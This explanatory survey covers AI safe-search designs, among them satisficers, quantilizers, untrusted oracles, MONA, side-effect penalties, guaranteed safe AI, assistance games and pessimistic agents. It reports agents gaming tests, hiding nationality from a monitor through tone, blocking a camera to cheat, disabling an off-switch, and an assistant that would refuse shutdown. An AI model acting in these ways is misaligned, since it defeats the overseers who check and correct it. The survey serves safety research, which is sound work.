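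Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two real, fairly small scoring models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also used an algorithm to search for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits, but its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point. A policy would therefore have little opportunity to use the trick on those models.

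Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but high true value is guaranteed only if the errors are also independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. They also warn that later scoring models may have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. A designer can prevent this particular failure by capping the score. Training might also find better policies than the useless ones, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect scores has worked as well as it has.

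### Stopping at good enough

An older idea is "satisficing," which Herbert Simon described in 1956. A satisficer stops searching at the first adequate option, meaning the first whose score passes a threshold.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong objected that a satisficer, an agent that only needs its expected score to reach a target, might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same aims would score at least as well, so if the satisficer can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to meet the target, and may be far easier than working out a complicated plan. He concluded that people should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximisers unless somebody finds a very good way to forbid this step.

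A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. Sally would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine.

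A satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, as other readers replied, but it also has no reason to avoid changing. The argument shows that becoming a maximiser, or building one to do the work, is often among the acceptable options. Whether the agent picks that option depends on the order in which it considers them, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify. A quantilizer avoids this problem by drawing its choice from a base distribution. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people almost never respond to a task by building a maximiser, a quantilizer will do so at most 1/q times as often as they do.

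Some readers suggested putting the limit inside the score, so that paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing. This removes some absurd choices. An agent that only needs an expected nine paperclips would accept a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹, but an agent with the capped score would turn it down. The capped agent still maximises its expected score, though, so once it has nine paperclips, it can raise that score a little by counting them again and again, or by guarding them against ever more unlikely accidents.

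In the SatisfIA project, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that do not maximise. Each agent has an "aspiration", a number that the expected total of some quantity should equal, so exceeding it counts as a failure, just as falling short does. The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state. If the aspiration lies between them, the agent finds one action suited to a total at or below the aspiration and one suited to a total at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the expected total equal the aspiration. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the aspiration to the new situation and repeats the process. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total exactly equals the original aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct and the task has a finite number of states and no loops.

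In their example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market or take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving in time, and once there it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the aspiration is an average of four apples. The agent could always walk and buy a second pack a third of the time, or it could always take the bus and buy two packs whenever it arrives in time. Both plans meet the aspiration, but the bus leaves the household with no apples a third of the time.

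Meeting the aspiration therefore doesn't make a plan safe. Heitzig and colleagues give a much worse case, in which an agent has to restore the Earth's average temperature and does so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Usually only one policy, or a few, will maximise a score, but a great many will meet an aspiration, so designers can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much a policy changes the world or how unpredictable its results are. Safety has to come from those criteria, and the theorem about hitting the target doesn't show that they are enough. The project also assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that learns its own way of deciding.

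### Drawing from an optimiser that nobody trusts

All these designs need a search that actually follows the rule. Simon Fischer has proposed a way of getting useful results from one that might not. Suppose an oracle is extremely good at finding outputs that pass a test, but may have goals of its own, and so may pick an output that passes the test and also serves those goals. Fischer assumes that such dangerous outputs are much rarer than acceptable ones, because it takes a lot of optimisation to make an output serve a hidden purpose as well. The method then works as follows:

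1. People write a test that a computer can run, and set the pass mark low enough that most passing outputs are harmless.
2. They choose a number m that is much larger than the number of dangerous outputs and much smaller than the number of acceptable ones.
3. They pick a random hash function, a formula that assigns every possible output a number from 0 to m − 1 in a haphazard way.
4. They ask the oracle for an output that passes the test and whose hash is 0.
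5. They check both conditions themselves and discard anything that fails.

Each output has a 1/m chance of hashing to 0. If there are 10³⁰ acceptable outputs and 10¹⁰ dangerous ones, and m is 10²⁰, the chance that any dangerous output qualifies is at most 1 in 10¹⁰. About 10¹⁰ acceptable outputs should qualify, so the oracle still has answers to find. The oracle still does the searching, but the random hash removes nearly all its freedom to choose among the answers. This is similar to a quantilizer that draws at random from all passing outputs, except that nobody has to trust the search.

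The design depends entirely on the counts in step 2, and Fischer doesn't know how to choose m in practice. If m is too high, no acceptable output qualifies, and the oracle returns nothing. Users may then be tempted to lower m and try again, but an oracle that deliberately withheld its answers could wait until m was low enough to let a dangerous one through. Fischer suggests comparing the answers of several different oracles, which works unless they all adopt the same strategy.

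The counts also depend on how outputs are encoded. If an output can contain meaningless padding up to a fixed length, shorter plans have far more padded versions, so the count is weighted towards short, ruthless plans, as Bensinger's random draw was. Fischer limits the method to modest tasks for related reasons. If someone asks for 10³⁰ paperclips, most outputs that pass the test are dangerous, whatever the oracle's goal. One reader doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare for any task large enough to stop others from building a lethal AI.

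Gwern Branwen objected that a plan can be disastrous because of what it leaves out. In his example, people ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, check it carefully for hostile steps, find none, and carry it out. But the plan uses a database with a default password that nobody thought to change, and by the next day strangers have copied the oracle and stripped out its safety training. The oracle didn't design the plan to cause this. There are far more ways for a computer system to be insecure than secure, so an ordinary plan is insecure unless somebody works hard to prevent it.

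Fischer agreed that such accidents are possible but thought them much easier to guard against than a superintelligent opponent. In this case, people could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Branwen answered that people have connected AI systems to the internet anyway, and that when so many ordinary options are unsafe, an oracle needs very little freedom to do harm. Even an oracle that could only choose between two respectable databases could always pick the one with the weaker default security.

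Another reader gave a convincing reply to this last point. With one bit of freedom left after the hash, the oracle chooses between two complete plans picked at random, rather than choosing which database to use. Both plans may well use the same database. The oracle can also refuse to answer, which gives it one more bit each time somebody asks. But the reply doesn't help if both plans are insecure, and on Branwen's account most plans are. Drawing at random from the acceptable plans protects people from an oracle that picks the worst one, but not from the flaws of a typical plan.

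That makes the method most promising where a typical acceptable output is harmless, as with formal mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Fischer believes that getting such proofs from an untrusted oracle is feasible. One reader agreed that this would probably be safe but noted that proofs alone would not stop others from building a dangerous AI.

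## Designs that restrict what is searched and check the result

Formal proofs suit Fischer's method because a proof does nothing to the world by itself. Designers can apply the same idea more directly by limiting which kinds of candidates the search may consider. If even the worst candidate is harmless, it doesn't matter how strong the search is or how badly it scores candidates.

### Limits on the domain

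*When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data points. Every candidate is a line, so statisticians don't worry that the computer will return a plan to take over the universe. Optimisation is safe when people understand the search, the score and the candidates well enough, and sometimes they can prove that no candidate is unsafe. They can't prove this for recurrent neural networks, which can in principle run any computer program.

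A chess program that can only choose legal moves can at worst lose the game, yet it plays much better than people do. The claim that safe search is impossible is therefore false unless it covers only tasks that involve acting on the wider world.

The protection comes from the list of candidates, and it disappears if the system has other ways to affect the game. An agent that plays chess by typing commands into a computer might also be able to edit the file that stores the position. Even a program that can only make moves uses memory, which other programs may need. In one contest, an evolved noughts-and-crosses program won by making the board so large that its opponents crashed while processing it. Training a chess program could similarly favour a way of searching that uses so much memory that the computer shuts down other programs, even though shutting them down isn't on the list of moves.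 The chess program would then have more memory and win more games.

A search over molecules is less safe than a search over chess moves because some molecules are poisons. A molecule does no harm until somebody makes it, so the danger depends on how well people check it first. Mathematics is a safer domain. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can add only proven facts to a library. It would learn from texts on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about people or the outside world. The AI models that have recently proved major theorems learned from far more than such texts, so they lack the protection of limited knowledge.

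Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that developers can limit an AI that manages a data centre to a set of safe actions. But many tasks people care about have no such natural boundary. An agent that uses a computer usually has many ways to reach the same result, so blocking the ones people think of may achieve little. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes systems that have large effects but only within a chosen domain. A reader commenting on the proposal thought the ideal would be an AI that reasons very well about one subject but can't reason about taking over the world, and that nobody yet knows how to build one.

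*Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, compares such systems to electrical wiring. The current in a wire could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers know enough physics to be sure it will stay in the wire. Dovetail hopes a theory of optimising systems could justify similar confidence. This is still a hypothesis, whereas the theory of electricity has already made safe wiring possible.

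### Limits on the horizon

An agent that has to act in the open world can still have a short planning horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. This is how agents learn to plan ahead, but it also teaches them tricks that they prepare in one step and profit from in another. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a different rule called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA:

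ordinary credit for an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA credit for an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer is a person or model that estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to detect a trick, because preparing one gets the agent no extra reward.

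Farquhar and colleagues compared the two rules in three environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent's answer to a sorting problem was to write the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and then write code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. In general, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary one but did better on tests that the researchers had held back. (They had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much to learn.)

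In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality to English.

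The last environment was a four-by-four grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the ordinary agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it performed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When the researchers started an agent off with the cheating strategy, MONA training removed it.

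The researchers calculated the approval in the grid experiment from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the result shows that the rule removes the incentive to cheat, but not that people could supply approval that good. Heath tried replacing the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath confirmed the original contrast using the released data, so nobody has yet independently replicated it at full scale.

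The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again determined the result. A very accurate forecast would cause the same problem, so the team's follow-up, *MONA three month later updates*, rules out approval based on a prediction market. The traders might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that it came from cheating.

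This limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Overseers who judged moves in advance would have marked it down, so MONA would probably never have learned it. But MONA can do more than imitate an expert. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from the next position onwards, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it makes the best available choice at each step assuming the expert will take over afterwards. These small improvements can add up. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most cheating.

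A more serious limit is that MONA does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge. An AI that designs a molecular machine in a single answer takes only one step, and the rule rewards it for making that answer look good. MONA restricts how an AI acts over time, so it offers little protection from the planner that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, which only writes plans down.

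### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the agent pursue its objective but penalises it for changing other things. Designers can't list everything that should stay the same, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids the need for a list. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. For example, breaking a vase makes the agent worse at every goal that involves vases. If power helps with most goals, gaining power also changes how well the agent could achieve most of the extra goals, so it is penalised too.

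The method is called attainable utility preservation. Let Qᵢ(action) be how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking an action. Then

penalty = sum over extra goals of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing), so the arbitrary units of the extra goals don't matter. λ sets how cautious the agent is. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty completed tasks without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of. Five random extra goals were enough, though none described the crate.

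The penalty can be too small to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, and the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. With future rewards discounted by 0.4% a step, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 on this goal. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. It would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down. In the experiments, an agent using the simplest version of the method did disable the switch.

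The remedy is to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each option and compare the results. The agent is running in one simulated future and off in the other, so the difference is large. But this requires an accurate model, and the agent is not penalized for effects that appear only after the simulation ends.

Other choices in the formula open loopholes of their own:

- If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it pays for changes that it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.
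- If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward and put the vase back, since the vase would have been destroyed without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.
- If only losses of ability count, the agent can avoid shutdown for free, because staying on makes it better at the extra goals. The formula therefore penalises gains as well.
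- If λ is too small, the side effects return. If it is above 1 in the grid worlds, the agent never finishes, because finishing ends the game and all its other prospects. The reward for reaching the goal is then 1 − λ, which is negative.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour, as it did in their grids. It is less promising for ambitious tasks, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a side effect from the effect people asked for. A cure for cancer would change what many people and institutions can do, and a disastrous plan might change the agent's own prospects less than a good one would. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the idea to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge.

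### Judging plans and finding them

All these restrictions leave some harmful candidates in the search, so people also need to check the results. The usual reason for optimism is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Trying a password takes a moment, but guessing it could take centuries. A checker can also make the search much easier if it can tell whether an unfinished answer can still succeed. A combination lock with 20 digits has 10²⁰ settings, but if it clicks at each correct digit, a thief needs at most 200 tries. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that such a checker makes some problems tractable that are intractable for a language model alone.

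Alex Turner, who led the work on side-effect penalties, replies that this advantage disappears when a system's only aim is to find the plan that a grader scores highest, because the system is then looking for the grader's mistakes. He imagines a boy who cares only about how his mother would rate his behaviour. At first the boy works hard, because that earns good ratings. As he understands her better, he finds that she also gives higher ratings for reasons unrelated to work. If he became superintelligent, he might find a meaningless scribble that makes her give a rating of ten million.

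Turner thinks that improving the grader along with the planner doesn't solve this, because the planner also gets better at modeling how the grader works. He thinks simpler goals don't help much either, since a strong enough search over real-world plans would fool a grader that counts diamonds as surely as one that judges human happiness. He concludes that designers should avoid building systems that aim for a high rating from a grader. He accepts that the problem is minor for a person choosing among three research projects, who might pick the wrong one in a bad mood, because that mistake wouldn't be fatal.

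How strongly the search selects for plans that get past the check matters as much as how good the check is. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of dangerous plans, and its mistakes are random and independent. If the planner can submit 100 versions of a dangerous plan, the chance that at least one is approved is 63%. A planner that learns from each rejection would need fewer attempts.

Keeping the check separate from training helps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a checking model when the checker's output is its training signal than when it is pursuing something largely unrelated to that output. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make money that starts sending out malicious software. A scanner might catch it, but if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training,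 the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. *The Verification Horizon* describes a similar problem for coding agents, where every available check is a proxy for what the user wanted and training widens the gap between the two.

Turner's objection has much less force against a mechanical proof checker. Each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and the program that confirms this can be a few hundred lines long. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a trustworthy source or how many failed versions came before it. An invalid proof can pass only by exploiting a bug in that program. Human readers are easier to fool, even when nobody is trying. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven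 years before one of them found the mistake.

An engineering plan is harder still to check. Its safety depends on facts that may not appear in it, such as the soil under a bridge, and the reader has to notice what is missing. Software is of intermediate difficulty. A customer could in theory prove that a contractor's large program does what they wanted and has no security holes. But writing down exactly what they wanted may take as much work as writing the program, and a security expert would still ask what the proof assumed about the computer.

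### What a proof of safety would need

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the reliability of proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a firm upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

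The proof can cover a single output, so nobody has to understand the AI that produced it. Unlike an ordinary objective, the specification is also something a system can satisfy completely, leaving nothing more to optimize.

The proposal mainly argues that testing isn't enough. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% once engineers understood the theory better. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests also provide little evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

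For some tasks, all three parts are feasible. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification is that both versions behave the same way and that the new one lacks certain security holes. The world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine wouldn't need to represent everything people value, which Yudkowsky thought a safe wish would require.

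For plans that act on the open world, some of these parts are harder to obtain than others. Small, reliable proof checkers already exist. Finding the proofs takes a lot of expert work, but AI can increasingly do it, and a bad proof will fail the check. Specifications exist for narrow properties such as avoiding collisions, but nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of harm. The part most clearly missing is a world model that is accurate enough and that people can inspect. A definition of harm would also depend on such a model, because whether advice harms someone depends on what happens when they follow it.

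Critics focus on the gap between the model and reality. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the two match. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even if they did, collecting accurate enough data would be very hard. He is therefore extremely sceptical that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

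Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model will be uncertain and want the guarantee to reflect this. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, that is about 90% for a thousand steps but only 37% for ten thousand. The limit ε also has to hold for the plan that the search selects, and a strong search may select a plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it. A valid proof would not rule this out, because it shows only that the plan is safe according to the model.

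People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring a proof that the plan is safe in every case. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour, but a realistic range will include people misusing almost any useful plan, so the plan can't be proved safe. Human biology is also hard to model. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

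In a discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple calls a framework for building such models "the hard part". He and his colleagues argue that it must be possible, because an AI that could carry out a complicated takeover would also need an accurate model of the world. But the AI's model might be unreadable to people. It would also need to be accurate only about the plan the AI meant to follow, whereas a safety guarantee needs a model that is accurate about every plan that might be approved.

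## Designs that change what the search aims at

The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want would hold whatever the planner's objective is. Other designs change the objective without weakening the search. The best known make the planner uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask them.

### A robot that asks first

In an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine share the objective of achieving what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each thing the person might want, and updates it by watching what the person does.

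Suppose the booking program finds a sailing holiday and estimates a 60% chance that the family would love it, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, which would be worth −10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 |
| Ask, and book only if the family agrees | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Asking is best because the family will veto the trip exactly when it would be bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, proves a general version of this. If the person decides rationally, a machine that serves the person's interests never gains by disabling its off switch, and it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone when it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad.

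The advantage of asking shrinks as the program becomes more certain. At 99% confidence, asking is worth 9.9 and booking at once is worth 9.8. If the family also gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth only 8.9, so the program books at once. In this example, the program asks only while its confidence is below the family's 90% reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that acting without asking is sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child switch it off.

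A machine may also have good reason not to ask when it knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an assistant to help delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

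| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. Always asking is optimal again if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can have the opposite effect. In some games, giving the user more information or letting the two exchange limited messages makes it optimal for the assistant to ask less often. A shared objective therefore doesn't ensure that an AI will defer to people if it knows much more than it can explain to them.

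Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next moves, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the rest. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

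The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was roughly right from the start. Nobody has a comparable collection for everything that people value. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train chatbots this way, using written task descriptions instead of houses, but they have not tried it.

### Whether the prior must already be right

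In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about assistance games, Shah said that several kinds of good behaviour follow from the mathematics. The machine asks useful questions, is careful about irreversible steps while it is unsure, and meanwhile does things that are good on any plausible view of what people want. Shah offered this as evidence that strong planning is compatible with helping people, but he did not claim that anyone could write such a program.

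Ngo replied that the same description fits AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It sends out scouts to learn what will win, plays safe while it is unsure, and makes moves that are good in any case. Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to investigate, but it doesn't make human welfare what the agent investigates. Shah agreed that uncertainty about an objective is equivalent to uncertainty about a fact, and said he had proved this himself.

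Yudkowsky's objection concerned what the machine would eventually conclude. To learn what people want from what they do, it needs a rule for how likely a person with given wants is to take each action. He said nobody knows a rule that would lead from observations to what people really want, and he expected nobody to find one. A weak assistant with the wrong rule would still catch someone about to fall off a cliff, because the objectives it considers mostly favour catching them. A stronger one would have more options, and the ones it rated best might have nothing to do with people. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so people can correct it only about that.

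MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from watching people, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no reason to defer to them. In the sailing example, this happens when the program's confidence exceeds the family's reliability. The program does no harm if its conclusion is right. But Soares pointed out that people want a machine to accept correction in case they have built it wrongly, and an assistance game doesn't protect them if they have.

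*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen even at the start. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants shape A, which needs a block at the side next. The robot thinks the person might want shape B, for which the next block can go either at the side or on top. It also assumes that people choose at random between equally good moves, so it expects someone who wants A to always place the block at the side and someone who wants B to do so half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of A. If the robot began with a probability above two thirds for B, B is still the likelier shape, and the robot adds the block that completes it. If the person places the block on top, the robot also completes B, so the person cannot prevent it.

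Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would place the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants A. They prove that this works in games where a single move can reveal the goal. The example supports Yudkowsky's point that everything depends on the assumed link between wants and actions, but it also shows that a better assumption can remove the problem, at least when the designers know that the person wants one of two shapes.

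Shah agrees that an assistant of this kind would eventually refuse to let people switch it off. He doesn't object to this if the assistant is right about what people want, just as parents shouldn't kill themselves because an angry toddler wishes them dead. He also argues that the assistant would have good reason to take its time learning about its objective. With billions of years ahead of it, spending a thousand years to learn one bit would be worthwhile if that bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result. He grants that the margin for error may be narrow, but doubts that a small mistake would make the assistant miss the plentiful evidence that people don't want to be murdered. He doesn't work on assistance games mainly because training selects a network by its behaviour, and nobody knows how to ensure that the selected network keeps this kind of uncertainty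 about its objective.

These objections don't refute Shah's mathematical claim. Soares even said that searching for a prior that leads to what people want is a fine guess at how to formalise part of the solution. Researchers still have to write that prior and build a powerful planner that uses it, and assistance games don't provide a method for either.

### Assuming the worst

A planner can also treat its uncertainty about how the world works as a reason for caution. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter define an agent that considers many models of the world, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. It selects the most probable models until they cover some fraction β of the total probability, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. If a familiar plan earns 0.7 under all of these models, and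 a new plan earns 1 under all but one and 0 under that one, the agent chooses the familiar plan.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor (a person or a trusted program) choose the next action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. They also prove that, for any event in a suitable class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause that event, even if the designers didn't list it as one to avoid.

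The true model of the world can be altered by adding a clause under which all rewards are zero forever once the agent causes event E. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the altered one. If the agent's worst-case calculation includes the altered model, the agent will avoid E. If describing the clause takes 20 bits, the altered model might be about a millionth as probable as the true one. An agent that ignores the least probable 5% could easily leave it out, so β may have to be as high as 99.9999%. The same reasoning applies to harmless events, so an agent cautious enough to avoid poisoning a river for the first time may also refuse to paint a fence an unusual colour.

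*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), describes a simpler way to get a similar effect. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for rewards as low as −L. After many good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new plan and may have a great deal to lose. For example, if the familiar plan is worth 0.9, the new one would otherwise bring 1, and L is 999, the agent rejects the new plan if it sees more than a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst reward. If the agent expects even its best plan to be worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

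Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step, and that the agent's own optimising never causes an event with a simple enough description before a mentor has caused it. The mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but this slowly becomes rarer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% a step, mentors following the theorem's schedule choose about 70% of the actions after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

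These results are evidence that a strong planner can avoid unfamiliar disasters without knowing what people value. They don't show that safe search is possible, because they guarantee performance only as good as a mentor's, while safe search has to find better plans than people could. The guarantees also don't cover disasters that a mentor causes first or that take a long description to specify. The agents are idealised too, since they weigh far more models than any computer could handle.

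### A predictor that takes no actions

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" based on related mathematics. It would produce theories to explain what it observes and answer questions by weighing those theories. It would not be an agent and would have no goals in the world. It could assist human scientists, or serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

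Averaging the theories' predictions is risky, because the true theory may predict harm while most of the others don't. In earlier work, Bengio and colleagues therefore looked for limits that depend on theories that are both plausible and cautious. A simple version of the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Give each theory a starting probability and update it with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.
2. Choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value.
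3. Keep every theory whose probability is above that level, and find the one that gives the proposed action the highest probability of harm.

Unless the unlucky case in step 2 occurs, the true probability of harm is no higher than the figure from step 3. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and δ is 1%. The system must then keep every theory with a probability of at least one in 100 million. There could be up to 100 million of them, and a single one that predicts a high probability of harm is enough to block an action. The limit may block too many actions for the system to do much useful work, at least until evidence has ruled out most of the theories that predict harm.

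The reasoning also assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers, that the system updates its beliefs exactly, and that somebody has defined harm. A real system would use a neural network to approximate the calculation. An agent searching hard for actions that pass the guardrail might then find actions whose risk of harm the network underestimates. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he argued that one line of code separates describing a plan from carrying it out.

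### Caring about the work or the verdict

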